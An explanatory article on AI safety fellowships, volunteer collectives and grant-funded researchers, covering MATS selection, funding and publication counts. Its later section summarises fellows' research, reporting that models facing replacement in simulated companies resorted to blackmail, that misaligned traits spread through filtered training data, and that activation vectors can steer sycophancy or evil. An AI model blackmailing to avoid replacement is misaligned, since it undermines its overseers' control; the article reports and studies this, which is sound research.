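# Fellowships, volunteer collectives and independent researchers in AI safety

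## What are safety fellowships, open collectives and grant-funded independents?

AI safety research is the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether through mistakes, misuse or loss of human control. Krakovna's *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (2019) divides the technical side into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (designing it to withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it in use).

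Universities and AI companies employ many AI safety researchers, but a good part of the research comes from people with neither kind of job. They work under three main arrangements. A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually paid placement in which a newcomer does a research project under a mentor. An open collective is a research group that anyone may join, whose members are mostly volunteers working in public. An independent researcher has no employer or university post and usually lives on grants or savings.

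| | Fellowship | Open collective | Independent researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Donors or an AI company, through the program | Mostly nobody; supporters donate computing power | A grantmaker, or the researcher's own savings |
| Who picks the question | The mentor, usually together with the fellow | Whichever member starts the project | The researcher, if a funder agrees |
| Who supervises | A mentor, often with help from program staff | Other members, informally | Nobody by default |
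| How long it lasts | Commonly ten weeks to six months, sometimes with an extension | Open-ended | The term of the grant |
| What counts as finished | A talk or poster, and ideally a paper | A released model, dataset, tool or paper | Whatever the researcher proposed to the funder |

Real organizations fit these columns loosely. Larkin's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists a 10-week fellowship in Cambridge (ERA), a 13-week one in London where small teams share a project (LASR Labs) and a five-month one in Berkeley that pays $8,400 a month (Astra). The largest fellowship, MATS (originally ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in one ten-week round, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Each MATS fellow joins a mentor stream, which consists of a mentor or mentoring team, their research subject and the fellows they take on. A research manager, who works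 for the program, helps fellows plan and finish their projects but does not direct the science. Fellows who need longer can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which they use mainly to finish and publish their work.

In an open collective, nobody assigns the work. EleutherAI, the best-known example, developed on a public server on the chat platform Discord. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, described how a project started there. A member with a question ran some experiments alone, recruited volunteers once others took an interest, and then asked for a share of the group's computing power, which depended on supporters such as the cloud company CoreWeave. The group had no formal membership, so people belonged if they considered themselves members. Its weakness was that volunteers lost interest, or finished their work late or not at all.

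EleutherAI fit the definition of an open collective better in 2022 than it does today. It became a non-profit institute in early 2023 and now has 15 full- and part-time staff and about a dozen regular volunteers. It runs its own mentored summer program and asks that people who come to learn about AI research mainly observe.

AI Safety Camp, a part-time program for volunteer teams, falls between a fellowship and a collective. Like a fellowship, it selects its participants and sets an end date, but the teams largely run themselves. *How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* covers a four-month online edition in which six teams each wrote a summary of their work and presented it at a closing weekend. Some also published a paper or a post.

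Independent researchers need a funder who will back a person without an institution. For years, a well-known place to apply was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a donor-supported fund that made many small grants to individuals. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, people could apply at any time and needed no introduction. The fund relied largely on part-time managers who spent most of their time on research, policy or running organizations. They chose whom to fund but did not supervise grantees day to day.

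### Comparison with a PhD and a company job

A PhD student has more time than a fellow, usually several years under a professor's supervision, and examiners must accept a thesis before the university awards the degree. MATS compares applying to its streams with applying to PhD supervisors, and the comparison is accurate for choosing a mentor. But MATS is independent of any university, and its fellows leave with a project and some contacts instead of a degree.

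Some of the short programs began partly as a lower-commitment way to find out whether research suits a person. In *AI Safety Research Camp*, the proposal for the first camp, the organizers contrasted it with the time and opportunity cost of a PhD or master's degree, but said they did not see it as a full replacement. Newcomers may get less practice at choosing a research question in a few months than they would in a degree. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, an early call for applicants, the MATS organizers said that for the first few months they generally preferred fellows to work on an established mentor's agenda rather than their own.

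A staff researcher at an AI company has a salary with no fixed end date and works on the company's own systems. For example, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, advertised for a *Senior Research Scientist, Reward Models* to lead research on how models learn human preferences. The results would directly shape Claude.

A fellowship run by such a company combines features of a staff job and an outside fellowship. When Anthropic launched its Fellows Program, it told applicants that fellows would not officially be its employees. It would still fund them, its researchers would lead the projects, and it aimed for every fellow to finish with a paper as first or joint first author. In the current version, Anthropic mentors pitch ideas, fellows choose among them and shape them, and the questions follow the company's overall research priorities. The company therefore pays fellows and largely sets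 their subject, as it does for staff, while the fixed term (now four months) and the public paper come from the fellowship model. Anthropic expects fellows to work primarily with open-source models and public interfaces, which outside researchers can also use.

The program also works as a hiring route. Anthropic says over 35% of past fellows joined the company full-time. In a job advertisement for the program's lead, it credited the fellowship and similar programs with a majority of its Alignment Science team's research papers and new hires in recent months. The term "fellow" now covers more kinds of work. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), aimed at engineering students, lists January 2027 tracks in machine-learning performance and reinforcement learning as well as safety and security. Future totals of Anthropic fellows may therefore overstate how many people the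 company has trained in safety.

### Chronology

The funding came before the programs. In February 2017 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity in the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, launched four donor funds (Vaughan 2017, *EA Funds beta launch*). The Centre's *Introducing the EA Funds* lists one as "Long-run future", managed by Nick Beckstead. This fund became the LTFF.

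The first AI Safety Camp met for ten days on Gran Canaria in April 2018. Linda Linsefors, who had been looking for other safety researchers to work with, started it with a handful of volunteers. They had planned a pilot in a 12-person apartment. When 32 people applied, they booked a whole hostel and accepted 25, four of whom could not come. Participants proposed the topics and formed five teams around the most popular ones.

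In July 2020, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao opened the EleutherAI server, hoping to reproduce GPT-3, a large language model that OpenAI had developed but not released for download.

MATS followed in the winter of 2021–22, under the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI). The organizers called the summer 2022 round their second, and *Applying to MATS*, a January 2026 post for prospective fellows, dates the program's start to late 2021. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for the program, which then consisted of two months of research under a mentor.

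Anthropic's program began as a pilot for 10 to 15 people. Project selection and mentor matching for the first cohort took place in March 2025. More than 200 fellows have taken part since.

The LTFF closed in 2026. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes its successor, which the same parent organization launched with a full-time team. That year, programs that had mostly served newcomers also began to recruit senior people. The Anthropic Residency, whose application round closed on November 22, is for professors, technical founders and senior engineers who want to move into AI research. Residents work on problems that Anthropic researchers outline, for six weeks to six months, and are paid at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. MATS also opened a residency, which Larkin describes as 6 to 24 months of salaried work on the researcher's own long-term agenda, at $155,000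 to $285,000 a year.

### Why these arrangements arose

A PhD student needs a professor who knows the subject, and in the late 2010s few people, professors or not, could train newcomers in AI safety. Linsefors and the other camp organizers wanted to get around this shortage, among other problems, but ran into it themselves when many senior researchers were slow to answer requests for advice. Four years later, the MATS organizers still described mentor time as their limiting constraint. These accounts come from founders making the case for their own programs, and none of them counted the available supervisors. Still, the programs were designed as one would expect if supervisors were scarce. The camp had no teachers and let participants help one another, while MATS screened applicants hard to avoid wasting mentors' time.

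Donors were also willing to pay individuals. The first camp cost €11,572, paid for by the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a safety nonprofit) and private donors. MATS offered its summer 2022 participants $6,000 for the training stage, another $16,000 at the end of the program, and housing. The organizers believed that many capable people stayed out of the field because they lacked contacts, peers or savings, or could not take the risk. Paying people who have no institution behind them can be difficult, though. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, a manager wrote that grants to individuals were among those that caused legal complications for the host charity.

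When EleutherAI started, almost no large language models were open to the public, so most outsiders could not study how one worked inside. EleutherAI's releases helped change that, and a person with a modest budget can now download a model and experiment on it. Anthropic gives its fellows roughly $15,000 a month for computing, and MATS gives $2,000 a week, according to Larkin, while someone living on a small personal grant may have to choose questions that need much less computing.

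Finally, these researchers could publish on LessWrong, a discussion site that carries a lot of alignment research, without waiting for a journal editor or referees. Moderators there mostly decide how prominent a post will be. In a comment on *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, for instance, one moderator explained a decision to put the announcement on the front page and said they were unsure what the policy should be. Organizations also publish research on their own blogs. Phang and colleagues mention findings that EleutherAI posted on its blog and never wrote up formally. Results published in these ways can reach readers within days, and any checking is left to those readers.

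### Measures of output and effect

Programs often report how many times later works have cited their research. According to *Applying to MATS*, by January 2026 MATS fellows had co-authored more than 160 papers with over 7,800 citations, an average of nearly 50 per paper. A few famous papers can account for most of the citations in an average like that, while many others are hardly cited. A citation that criticizes a paper also counts the same as one that builds on it.

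The h-index is less sensitive to a single highly cited paper. It is the largest number *h* for which *h* papers have at least *h* citations each, so five papers with 10, 8, 5, 4 and 3 citations give an h-index of 4. The same MATS post reports an h-index of 40 for the organization. This means that 40 papers have at least 40 citations each, which accounts for 1,600 citations, but it doesn't show how the other 6,200 or so are spread. Neither measure can fall as a program ages and publishes more, so both favor old, large programs over new, small ones.

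A workshop paper is accepted at a conference's side event, normally after lighter review than main-conference papers receive. A paper at the Safe ML workshop that Krakovna co-organized at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, is therefore weaker evidence of quality than one in ICLR's main program, though both can carry the ICLR name on a résumé. Workshop papers can still describe major work, such as EleutherAI's GPT-NeoX-20B, the largest publicly available English language model at its release.

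Claims about careers require a different measure, the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the program or grant. If eight of ten alumni work in AI safety and six would have done so anyway, the effect is two careers. It is hard to observe how many would have done so anyway. After the first camp, Linsefors reported that at least two participants had changed their career plans toward AI safety, and noted that many of the others were already junior researchers or had made up their minds before they came.

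Much of the evidence on that question comes from surveys, which have response bias when the people who answer differ from those who do not. *Applying to MATS* reports that fellows rated a recent MATS program 9.4 out of 10 on average. If the least satisfied fellows skipped the survey, the average for the whole cohort would be lower.

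## How does a mentorship fellowship choose its people and run their projects?

MATS publishes enough about its process for a reader to follow a fellow from start to finish. Its latest cohort ended on December 4, 2026, after 10 weeks in Berkeley and London. It was the program's first autumn cohort, part of a move to three cohorts a year.

### From application to offer

Applicants for the autumn fellowship had until June 7 to submit a general application, which MATS expected to take one to two hours. They could be of any nationality and didn't need experience in AI safety. MATS bans the use of language models in applications except where a form or test allows it, monitors for violations, and may disqualify people who break the rule.

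Applicants first chose one or more of seven tracks, which MATS's *Autumn 2026* lists as empirical research, theory, strategy and forecasting, policy and governance, systems security, biosecurity, and founding and field-building (starting new organizations). Those who advanced then applied to as many mentor streams within their tracks as they wished. A stream might also require an interview, a coding test or a writing sample.

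The general application for the next MATS round, Winter 2027, includes a 20-minute test of numerical, probabilistic and spatial reasoning. Applicants to the empirical track who get past this stage take one or both of two standard assessments. One tests coding and takes three to five hours. The other tests "research taste", which roughly means judgment about which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. The remaining applicants then rank the streams they want. Mentors read the applications to their own streams, often hold interviews or set work tests, and rank the people they would like to take.

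A matching process then combines the two sets of rankings. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, each successful applicant gets a single offer, even if mentors in several streams wanted them. In 2024, mentors chose separately. In *My experience applying to MATS 6.0*, an applicant reports that twelve mentors invited them to interview and five accepted them, but they turned the program down for another opportunity. The single offer means an applicant can no longer hold several places while deciding.

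MATS says it selects about 4–7% of applicants.

### What the offer contains

Autumn 2026 fellows received a stipend of $5,000 a month and a compute budget of $8,000 a month (for renting processors or paying for access to AI models). MATS also covered their housing, meals and travel. The program seems to count a month as four weeks, since it gives the Winter 2027 stipend as both $1,600 a week and $6,400 a month. On that basis, an autumn fellow received about $12,500 over the 10 weeks and could spend about $20,000 on compute.

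These terms change from round to round. In its call for Summer 2026, MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and a $12,000 compute budget for 12 weeks. The autumn cohort had the same stipend but twice as much compute per week. For Winter 2027, MATS raised the stipend by 28% and the compute limit for technical streams to $16,000 a month. The stipend is a grant rather than a wage, and fellows may owe tax on it depending on where they live.

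### Settling on a project

MATS chooses its mentors largely on ratings from outside advisers. Each stream has its own research agenda, so fellows have already made the biggest decision about their subject by the time they arrive. How much they can still decide depends on the mentor, and this varied a lot among the autumn streams.

The more restrictive mentors set the research direction themselves. In a stream on defensive cybersecurity benchmarks, they let fellows decide how to pursue it. In a stream on scheming, in which an AI system covertly works against its developers' intentions, the mentors said before the program that they didn't yet know exactly what the project would look like. Other mentors offered a short list of projects and discussed them with each fellow. At the Alignment Research Center, a Berkeley nonprofit that looks for mathematical explanations of how neural networks behave,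 mentor and fellow chose together, and most fellows could expect to work on more than one project. One biosecurity mentor let fellows propose almost anything in the area, as long as the mentor agreed it was useful and feasible.

The Anthropic stream is a group of mentors from that company who share one application. They pitched projects at the start of the program, and fellows could also pitch their own. Fellows then had about a week to try projects out before submitting their preferences, and received their assignments in the second week. A trial week takes up a tenth of a 10-week program, but fellows would lose more time if they discovered in week five that an experiment can't work.

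### Mentors, research managers and milestones

MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between, but arrangements vary. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center meet their mentors for at least an hour a week, sometimes two or three. The biosecurity mentor who allowed a free choice of project offered half an hour every Monday and Thursday, and warned applicants not to expect help with debugging code. An hour is a small part of a 40-hour week, so fellows have to make most day-to-day decisions without their mentor.

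The research manager fills some of that gap. In *About my job*, a senior research manager in MATS's London office described weekly one-to-one meetings of about 30 minutes. The manager uses them to ask how the fellow and the project are doing, look for weaknesses in proposed experiments, help set goals for the next week and work out what the fellow needs to ask the mentor. Preparing those questions probably matters most when a mentor has only half an hour.

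*What I like about MATS and research management* describes a sharper division of labor, in which mentor and fellow talk only about research, for 30 minutes a week by default, and the manager works with the fellow on everything else. That includes holding fellows to their goals for research or job applications and helping MATS track their engagement. Fellows therefore confide in someone who also passes information to the program. The senior manager in London considered the fellows the core responsibility of the job.

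MATS sets two formal milestones, neither of which requires a finished paper. Around the middle of the program, fellows usually submit a research plan describing what they want to find out and how. In a 10-week program, that leaves about five weeks to carry it out. At the end, they present their work at a symposium, which *Applying to MATS* describes as a poster session attended by members of the AI safety community.

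### The extension

The 6- to 12-month MATS extension starts about two weeks after the main program. Fellows need a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get it, and reviewers also assess their milestone work in a double-blind process. Autumn 2026 fellows who are accepted receive $7,680 a month and the same compute budget as in the main program, and MATS expects them to work with considerable autonomy.

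MATS has given several figures for how many fellows receive an extension. The call for Autumn 2026 said that over 80% of fellows receive one, while the program's website says that roughly 80% of those who apply are accepted. *Applying to MATS* says that about 75% of all fellows continue. The last two figures are compatible if about 94% of fellows apply, and the autumn call was probably loosely worded. On any of these figures, most fellows spend 8 to 14 months in the program rather than 10 weeks. MATS estimates that the extension accounts for about 60% of all the time fellows spend in the program.

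The extension used to be shorter and harder to get. In spring 2024 it lasted four months, and MATS accepted 72% of the 50 people who applied. Past fellows and contractors judged the applicants' research plans, and applicants had to find their own funding, generally from the LTFF or Open Philanthropy. MATS now arranges the money, so fellows no longer have to persuade a separate funder mid-project.

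In MATS's surveys and interviews, almost all the 2024 fellows who responded said that after 10 weeks they had only begun to build momentum and were far from publishable results. Of the 36 fellows, 16 answered one survey and 18 answered the other. Those who answered may have been more satisfied than the rest, but their complaint about time is easy to believe because a fellow may not have a research plan until week five.

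### The Anthropic Fellows Program

Anthropic's fellowship gives people more time and money from the start but covers a narrower range of subjects. The terms below are for its 2026 cohorts.

| | MATS, Autumn 2026 | Anthropic Fellows Program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 weeks, then usually a 6–12 month extension | 4 months, with a possible extension |
| Stipend | $5,000 a month | $3,850 a week |
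| Compute | $8,000 a month | About $15,000 a month |
| Housing and meals | Provided | Not among the listed benefits |
| Subjects | Set by mentors from many organizations | Set by the company and its mentors |
| Visas | Support for US J-1 visas | No sponsorship |

Over four months, $3,850 a week comes to about $66,000. The weekly rate is roughly three times that of MATS, although MATS's free housing in Berkeley or London makes up part of the difference. The rate may be out of date for newer cohorts. A job-board copy of Anthropic's advertisement for January 2027 lists $4,615 a week, but only for the economics and policy workstream.

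Anthropic names the research areas in advance. For the cohorts that started in May and July 2026, they included overseeing models more capable than their overseers, making models robust to misuse, building deliberately misaligned models to study ("model organisms"), examining models' internal workings, and studying the possible welfare of AI systems. A MATS applicant who isn't interested in any of these can apply to a stream run by another organization.

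The two programs also match people to mentors at different stages. MATS mentors normally choose their fellows before offers go out. Anthropic admits fellows after an application, reference checks, technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion, and only then are they matched with projects and mentors. This probably favors generalists, since admission doesn't depend on convincing a particular mentor. Anthropic's applicants need to be fluent in the programming language Python and have the right to work in the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. A foreign researcher without that right could still join MATS in Berkeley on a J-1 visa.

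Anthropic's posting for the cohort due to start in late September 2026 covers five workstreams. By default, the company considers each candidate for all five, including workstreams whose projects aim to make models more capable. It says it is working to separate the safety and security applications from the others. For now, people who want to do only safety research have to state that preference on the application form.

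### How MATS scored its Summer 2026 applicants

Neither program's public pages explain in detail how it scores applicants. An unsigned MATS selection analysis (2026), dated May 10, does so for the Summer 2026 cohort, but there are reasons to treat it with some caution. It is on a free web-hosting address rather than MATS's own website, and its prose contradicts its tables in several places. Its technical notes refer to an instruction file of the kind that Anthropic's coding assistant reads, so an AI system probably did part of the work. However, it draws on detailed application records that outsiders would not normally have, and its overall admission rate of 5.7% falls within the 4–7% range that MATS gives.

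Summer 2026 was the first round with a central review. Before that, each stream reviewed its own applicants, with some central scoring added in the previous cohort. According to the analysis, a language model did the first screening and then graded applicants' materials against written criteria, although the program forbids applicants to write with one. People first took part at the last stage, when mentors reviewed and ranked the applicants to their streams.

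The page *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these counts:

| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the last stage | 804 | 36.5% |
| Got a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The analysis's overview instead says that about 600 people reached the last stage and about 120 received offers. The smaller difference is only rounding. The larger one may exist because 600 refers to the empirical track, where the same page counts 638 people. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* also mentions three special routes that let some applicants reach the last stage without a high enough score. But another page counts 791 empirical applicants at that stage, so no single figure is reliable.

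For the empirical track, the score combined three parts, each on a scale that appears to run from 0 to 4:

Score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

The mark for technical execution was itself a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and mathematics (20%). MATS also multiplied the research mark by 1.0 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the streams they wanted, 0.85 if it was adjacent and 0.60 if it was distant.

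A hypothetical applicant, a physicist with an excellent research record in a neighboring field, gets 4 for research, 2 for machine-learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills.

- Research skills: 4 × 0.85 = 3.4
- Technical execution: 0.50 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.7
- Score: 0.50 × 3.4 + 0.35 × 2.7 + 0.15 × 3 = 3.095

If the grader had called the physicist's field distant instead of adjacent, the score would have fallen by half a point, to 2.595. Raising the machine-learning mark from 2 to 4 would add back only 0.35. Mathematics counts for 7% of the total, so even a perfect mark adds little. The formula suits some streams better than others. The analysis found that interpretability streams, which study models' internal workings, weighted mathematics heavily when ranking people, while control and oversight streams favored software engineering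 and soft skills.

*Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that MATS also scored applicants from 0 to 100 on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering, and describes this as an effective screen that is easy to run. The score may identify people who have read widely about AI safety, but it could also count against equally well-read applicants who disagree with the reference ordering.

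### Whether applications predict performance

A selection method can succeed by picking the people mentors want or by picking people who go on to do good work, and the analysis tests for both.

For the first, it uses AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1.0 means that every admitted applicant outscored every rejected one.

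*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* measures how well scores on a commercial coding test distinguished admitted from rejected applicants in the three MATS cohorts before Summer 2026. The AUCs were 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78, so in the last cohort a randomly chosen admitted applicant would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one about 78% of the time. This is partly to be expected, because reviewers could see the scores.

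The test was much worse at predicting how mentors later rated the fellows' work, safety knowledge and motivation. The rank correlation between test scores and ratings is 1 if both put the fellows in the same order, 0 if there is no relation and −1 if the order is reversed. For the three cohorts, it was −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. Each figure is based on only 57 to 71 fellows, so the margin of error is about 0.25 either way and none of them clearly differs from zero.

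The page *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* widens the question to everything MATS had recorded in a usable form, such as education, coding scores and, in the two later cohorts, reviewers' marks for publications and research independence. Together these features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variance in mentors' ratings in the three cohorts, where 100% would mean they predicted every rating exactly. The accompanying text says the features explain under 25%, which is wrong for two of the cohorts.

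Even the correct percentages probably overstate the application's predictive value, because a statistical model with many features and few people will fit some of the noise. With 67 fellows, seven meaningless features would explain about 11% of the variance on average, and the model behind the 34% figure had at least seven. The 8% figure for the earliest cohort, whose model had fewer features, is close to what chance alone would produce. Much of the unexplained variance may depend on things no application could contain, such as whether the fellow and mentor get along or the project turns out to be feasible.

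These results may be too pessimistic, because mentors rate only the people who got in, and those people resemble one another more than applicants in general do. This problem, which statisticians call range restriction, can make a useful predictor look useless, since selection has removed most of the differences it would have picked up.

The Summer 2026 score illustrates the effect. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measured how well the score predicted which empirical applicants at least one stream would rank. The AUC was 0.82 in the whole pool, but only 0.68 among those who had reached the last stage. The higher figure is somewhat circular, since mentors never saw most of the low-scoring applicants. The lower one avoids this problem but leaves out most of the weak applicants, whom the score may have correctly screened out.

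A standard formula shows how much a correlation can shrink when people are selected on the predictor itself:

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among all applicants, r′ is the correlation among those admitted, and u is the spread of scores among the admitted divided by the spread among all applicants. If r is 0.5 and the spread among the admitted is half that among all applicants, r′ is about 0.28. A correlation of that size would be hard to distinguish from zero in a cohort of 60 fellows.

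Across the three cohorts, though, the average correlation for the coding test is about −0.09, with a margin of roughly 0.14. Shrinkage of this size would not bring a correlation of 0.5 down that far, but selection can also distort the results in another way. Suppose MATS admits people who are either excellent coders or unusually committed to AI safety. Among those admitted, the better coders will tend to be less committed, even if the two traits are unrelated among applicants, because committed people can get in with modest coding scores while less committed people need high ones. There is a hint of this in all three cohorts, where fellows with higher coding scores tended to get lower marks from their mentors for "mission alignment", with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14.

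The coding test is therefore probably a poor guide to which admitted fellow will do best. It may still keep out people who couldn't have done the work, but the ratings of admitted fellows can't show whether it does. The analysis recommended that MATS drop the test or give it less weight, though it acknowledged that there might be other reasons to keep one. The Winter 2027 process, which opened three months later, still includes a coding assessment for the empirical track.

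The analysis also found that mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four cohorts, even as the selection process changed. It concludes that the applicant pool limits quality more than the scoring method does. That may be right, but mentors could also be comparing fellows with other people they have supervised recently, which would keep the average flat even if fellows were getting better.

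To measure how well its application predicts success, MATS would have to admit some people it would normally reject, ideally at random, and compare their results with everyone else's. That would use scarce mentor time on applicants who look weaker. A student group at Yale ran a partial version of this test with a much smaller fellowship. *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive* reports that after two years the organizers had found no evidence that their interview scores predicted who would stay engaged. They then admitted everyone they interviewed, which let them test the scores on people they might otherwise have rejected.

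## What research have the fellowships produced?

By August 2026, MATS fellows had co-authored more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations, according to MATS. Anthropic says over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship.

### Publication counts

MATS updates its count when it advertises for applicants. The first row of the table below comes from the call it issued in autumn 2025, when it counted only papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post papers without peer review. The second row comes from the call for Summer 2026, the third from *Apply by Jun. 7* (Dhan, 2026), a mailing on the program's behalf, and the last from the call for Winter 2027. The two right-hand columns each show one total divided by another.

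| Date | Fellows | Papers | Citations | Papers per fellow | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | 450+ | 115+ | 5,200+ | 0.26 | 45 |
| Winter 2025–26 | 446 | 150+ | 7,400+ | 0.34 | 49 |
| June 2026 | 500+ | 200+ | 12,300+ | 0.40 | 62 |
| August 2026 | 631 | 215+ | 17,000+ | 0.34 | 79 |

Between June and August, citations rose by 38% while the number of papers rose by about 8%. Existing papers seldom gain citations that fast, so MATS probably also changed its records or its way of counting. Most entries in MATS's cohort paper lists, *Winter 2023* and *Winter 2024*, are dated August 17, 2026, although the papers are years older. This suggests a bulk update that month.

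Neither average describes a typical fellow or a typical paper. Fellows often share a paper, so a figure of 0.34 papers per fellow doesn't necessarily mean that most fellows publish nothing. The 19 papers on the Winter 2024 list have two fellows each on average, and one has five.

A better measure is the share of fellows who have published at all. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the unsigned selection analysis from May 2026, reports that 215 of 382 past fellows (56%) had at least one publication. The newest cohort had had only about six months to publish, and 12 of its 87 fellows had done so. Excluding that cohort, the share is 69%.

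The same data suggest that the extension helps fellows publish. The analysis gives most cohorts two rows, such as "8.0" and "8.1", without explaining the difference. The second row is probably for extension fellows, since the 8.1 row has 75 people and MATS reported that 75 of its 98 Summer 2025 fellows were continuing into the extension. If so, 75% of extension fellows had published, compared with 59% of those who left after the main program (again leaving out the newest cohort). Some of this gap must come from selection, since MATS grants extensions to people whose projects already look strong.

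The average number of citations per paper hides even more variation. On the Winter 2024 list, the mean is 65 citations and the median is 20. One paper, which the fellow Arjun Panickssery wrote with two other researchers, accounts for 449 of the 1,238 citations. It showed that language models can recognize their own writing and tend to score it above writing of equal quality by people or other models. Four papers on the list have two citations each. On the Winter 2023 list, three of the eight papers account for three-quarters of the citations. Together, the eight papers received about 15% of the 17,000 citations that MATS reports for its whole history.

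Anthropic's percentage has fallen to 65%. In its advertisement for cohorts starting in July 2026 and later, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that recent fellows were less productive. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and the program has grown quickly, so many fellows have only recently finished. Both figures are below the program's original aim of a paper from every fellow.

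### What Anthropic's fellows have worked on

Some of Anthropic's fellows built AI agents that found weaknesses in blockchain contracts that an attacker could have used to take $4.6 million. Others released a free tool for tracing the internal steps a model takes to reach an answer. In another project, fellows put 16 models in simulated companies where they could send emails and read sensitive information. Models from several developers resorted to blackmail or other harmful acts when they faced replacement. One fellow's method for blocking new jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) became a key part of the safeguards on some of Anthropic's models.

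Three other projects have drawn particular attention: subliminal learning, persona vectors and Petri.

### Subliminal learning

AI developers often train one model, called the student, on the output of another, called the teacher. This is a cheap way to pass on the teacher's abilities. To avoid passing on unwanted behavior too, developers can remove objectionable text from the teacher's output before training. Alex Cloud and colleagues tested whether this filtering is enough, and *Nature* published their results in April 2026.

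The experiment had five steps:

1. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to love owls.
2. They had it write sequences of numbers.
3. They removed anything that referred to owls.
4. They trained a second copy of GPT-4.1 on the numbers.
5. They asked this student for its favorite animal.

According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), student models named their teacher model's favorite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students whose teacher had no favorite. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers.

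More worryingly, harmful tendencies spread in the same way. The researchers took numbers from a misaligned teacher, removed those with negative associations, and trained a student on the rest, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes one student that proposed eliminating humanity when asked what it would do as ruler of the world.

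The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were built on the same model. The numbers probably carry faint traces of the teacher's internal settings, which affect only a student that starts from nearly the same settings. If the numbers contained a code that any model could learn, students built on other models should have picked it up too. The researchers say the mechanism is still unclear.

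The finding is a concern even though it is limited to matching models, because a company may well train its next model on text from its current one. If the current model has a hidden flaw, checking the text for bad content may not stop the flaw from spreading. Oskar Hollinsworth of the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, who reviewed the study for *Nature*, told Live Science that accidents of this kind seemed more likely than deliberate misuse by the largest AI companies. The study's main limitation is that most of the traits were simple, such as a favorite animal, and the researchers say more work is needed on how complex traits might spread.

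Anthropic credits the project to its fellows, but other organizations could also claim credit. Co-author Owain Evans directs another research group, Truthful AI. Cloud was a MATS fellow in Winter 2024 and a researcher at Anthropic by the time the study appeared in *Nature*. MATS also lists James Chua, the third author, as a fellow on a paper from Summer 2024. People trained in fellowships were therefore prominent in the work, but readers can't tell from the author list who thought of the experiment.

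### Persona vectors

A chatbot can pick up an unwanted character trait, such as a habit of flattering users, while its developers are training it for something else. Runjin Chen and colleagues developed a way to detect and adjust such traits using the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

*Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes the method. A researcher names a trait and defines it in a sentence or two. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then writes pairs of instructions, one telling the target model to show the trait and the other telling it to do the opposite. Claude also writes 40 neutral questions, such as one about how people should treat animals. The target model answers each question ten times under each instruction, and the researchers record its activations at one layer of the network. The persona vector is the difference between the two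 averages:

v = (average activations with the trait) − (average activations with its opposite)

Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of answers have in common. Suppose a network had only two activations, averaging 5 and 3 in cruel answers and 1 and 3 in kind ones. The vector would be (4, 0). The second activation, which might reflect that all the answers are in English, cancels out.

To change the model's behavior, researchers add a multiple of the vector to the activations *h* while the model is writing:

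h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it.

Chen and colleagues tried this on two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, with three traits: evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. They found three uses for the vectors. First, the closer a model's activations were to the vector just before it answered, the more strongly the answer tended to show the trait, so a developer could use the vector as a warning sign. Second, subtracting the vector while the model was writing weakened the trait, but also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Third, the vectors helped predict which of eight training datasets would make a trait worse, before anyone had trained a model on them.

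The researchers also found that they could avoid the loss in MMLU score by *adding* the unwanted vector during training. Because the vector already pushed the model toward the trait, the model could fit the training data without itself shifting toward the trait. When they removed the vector afterward, the model showed less of the trait than it would have after ordinary training.

The evidence is limited because the models tested, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, are far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and because another AI model, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how strongly each answer showed a trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes later work in which other researchers extracted ten vectors, two for each of the "Big Five" dimensions psychologists use to describe personality, and combined them to control several traits at once.

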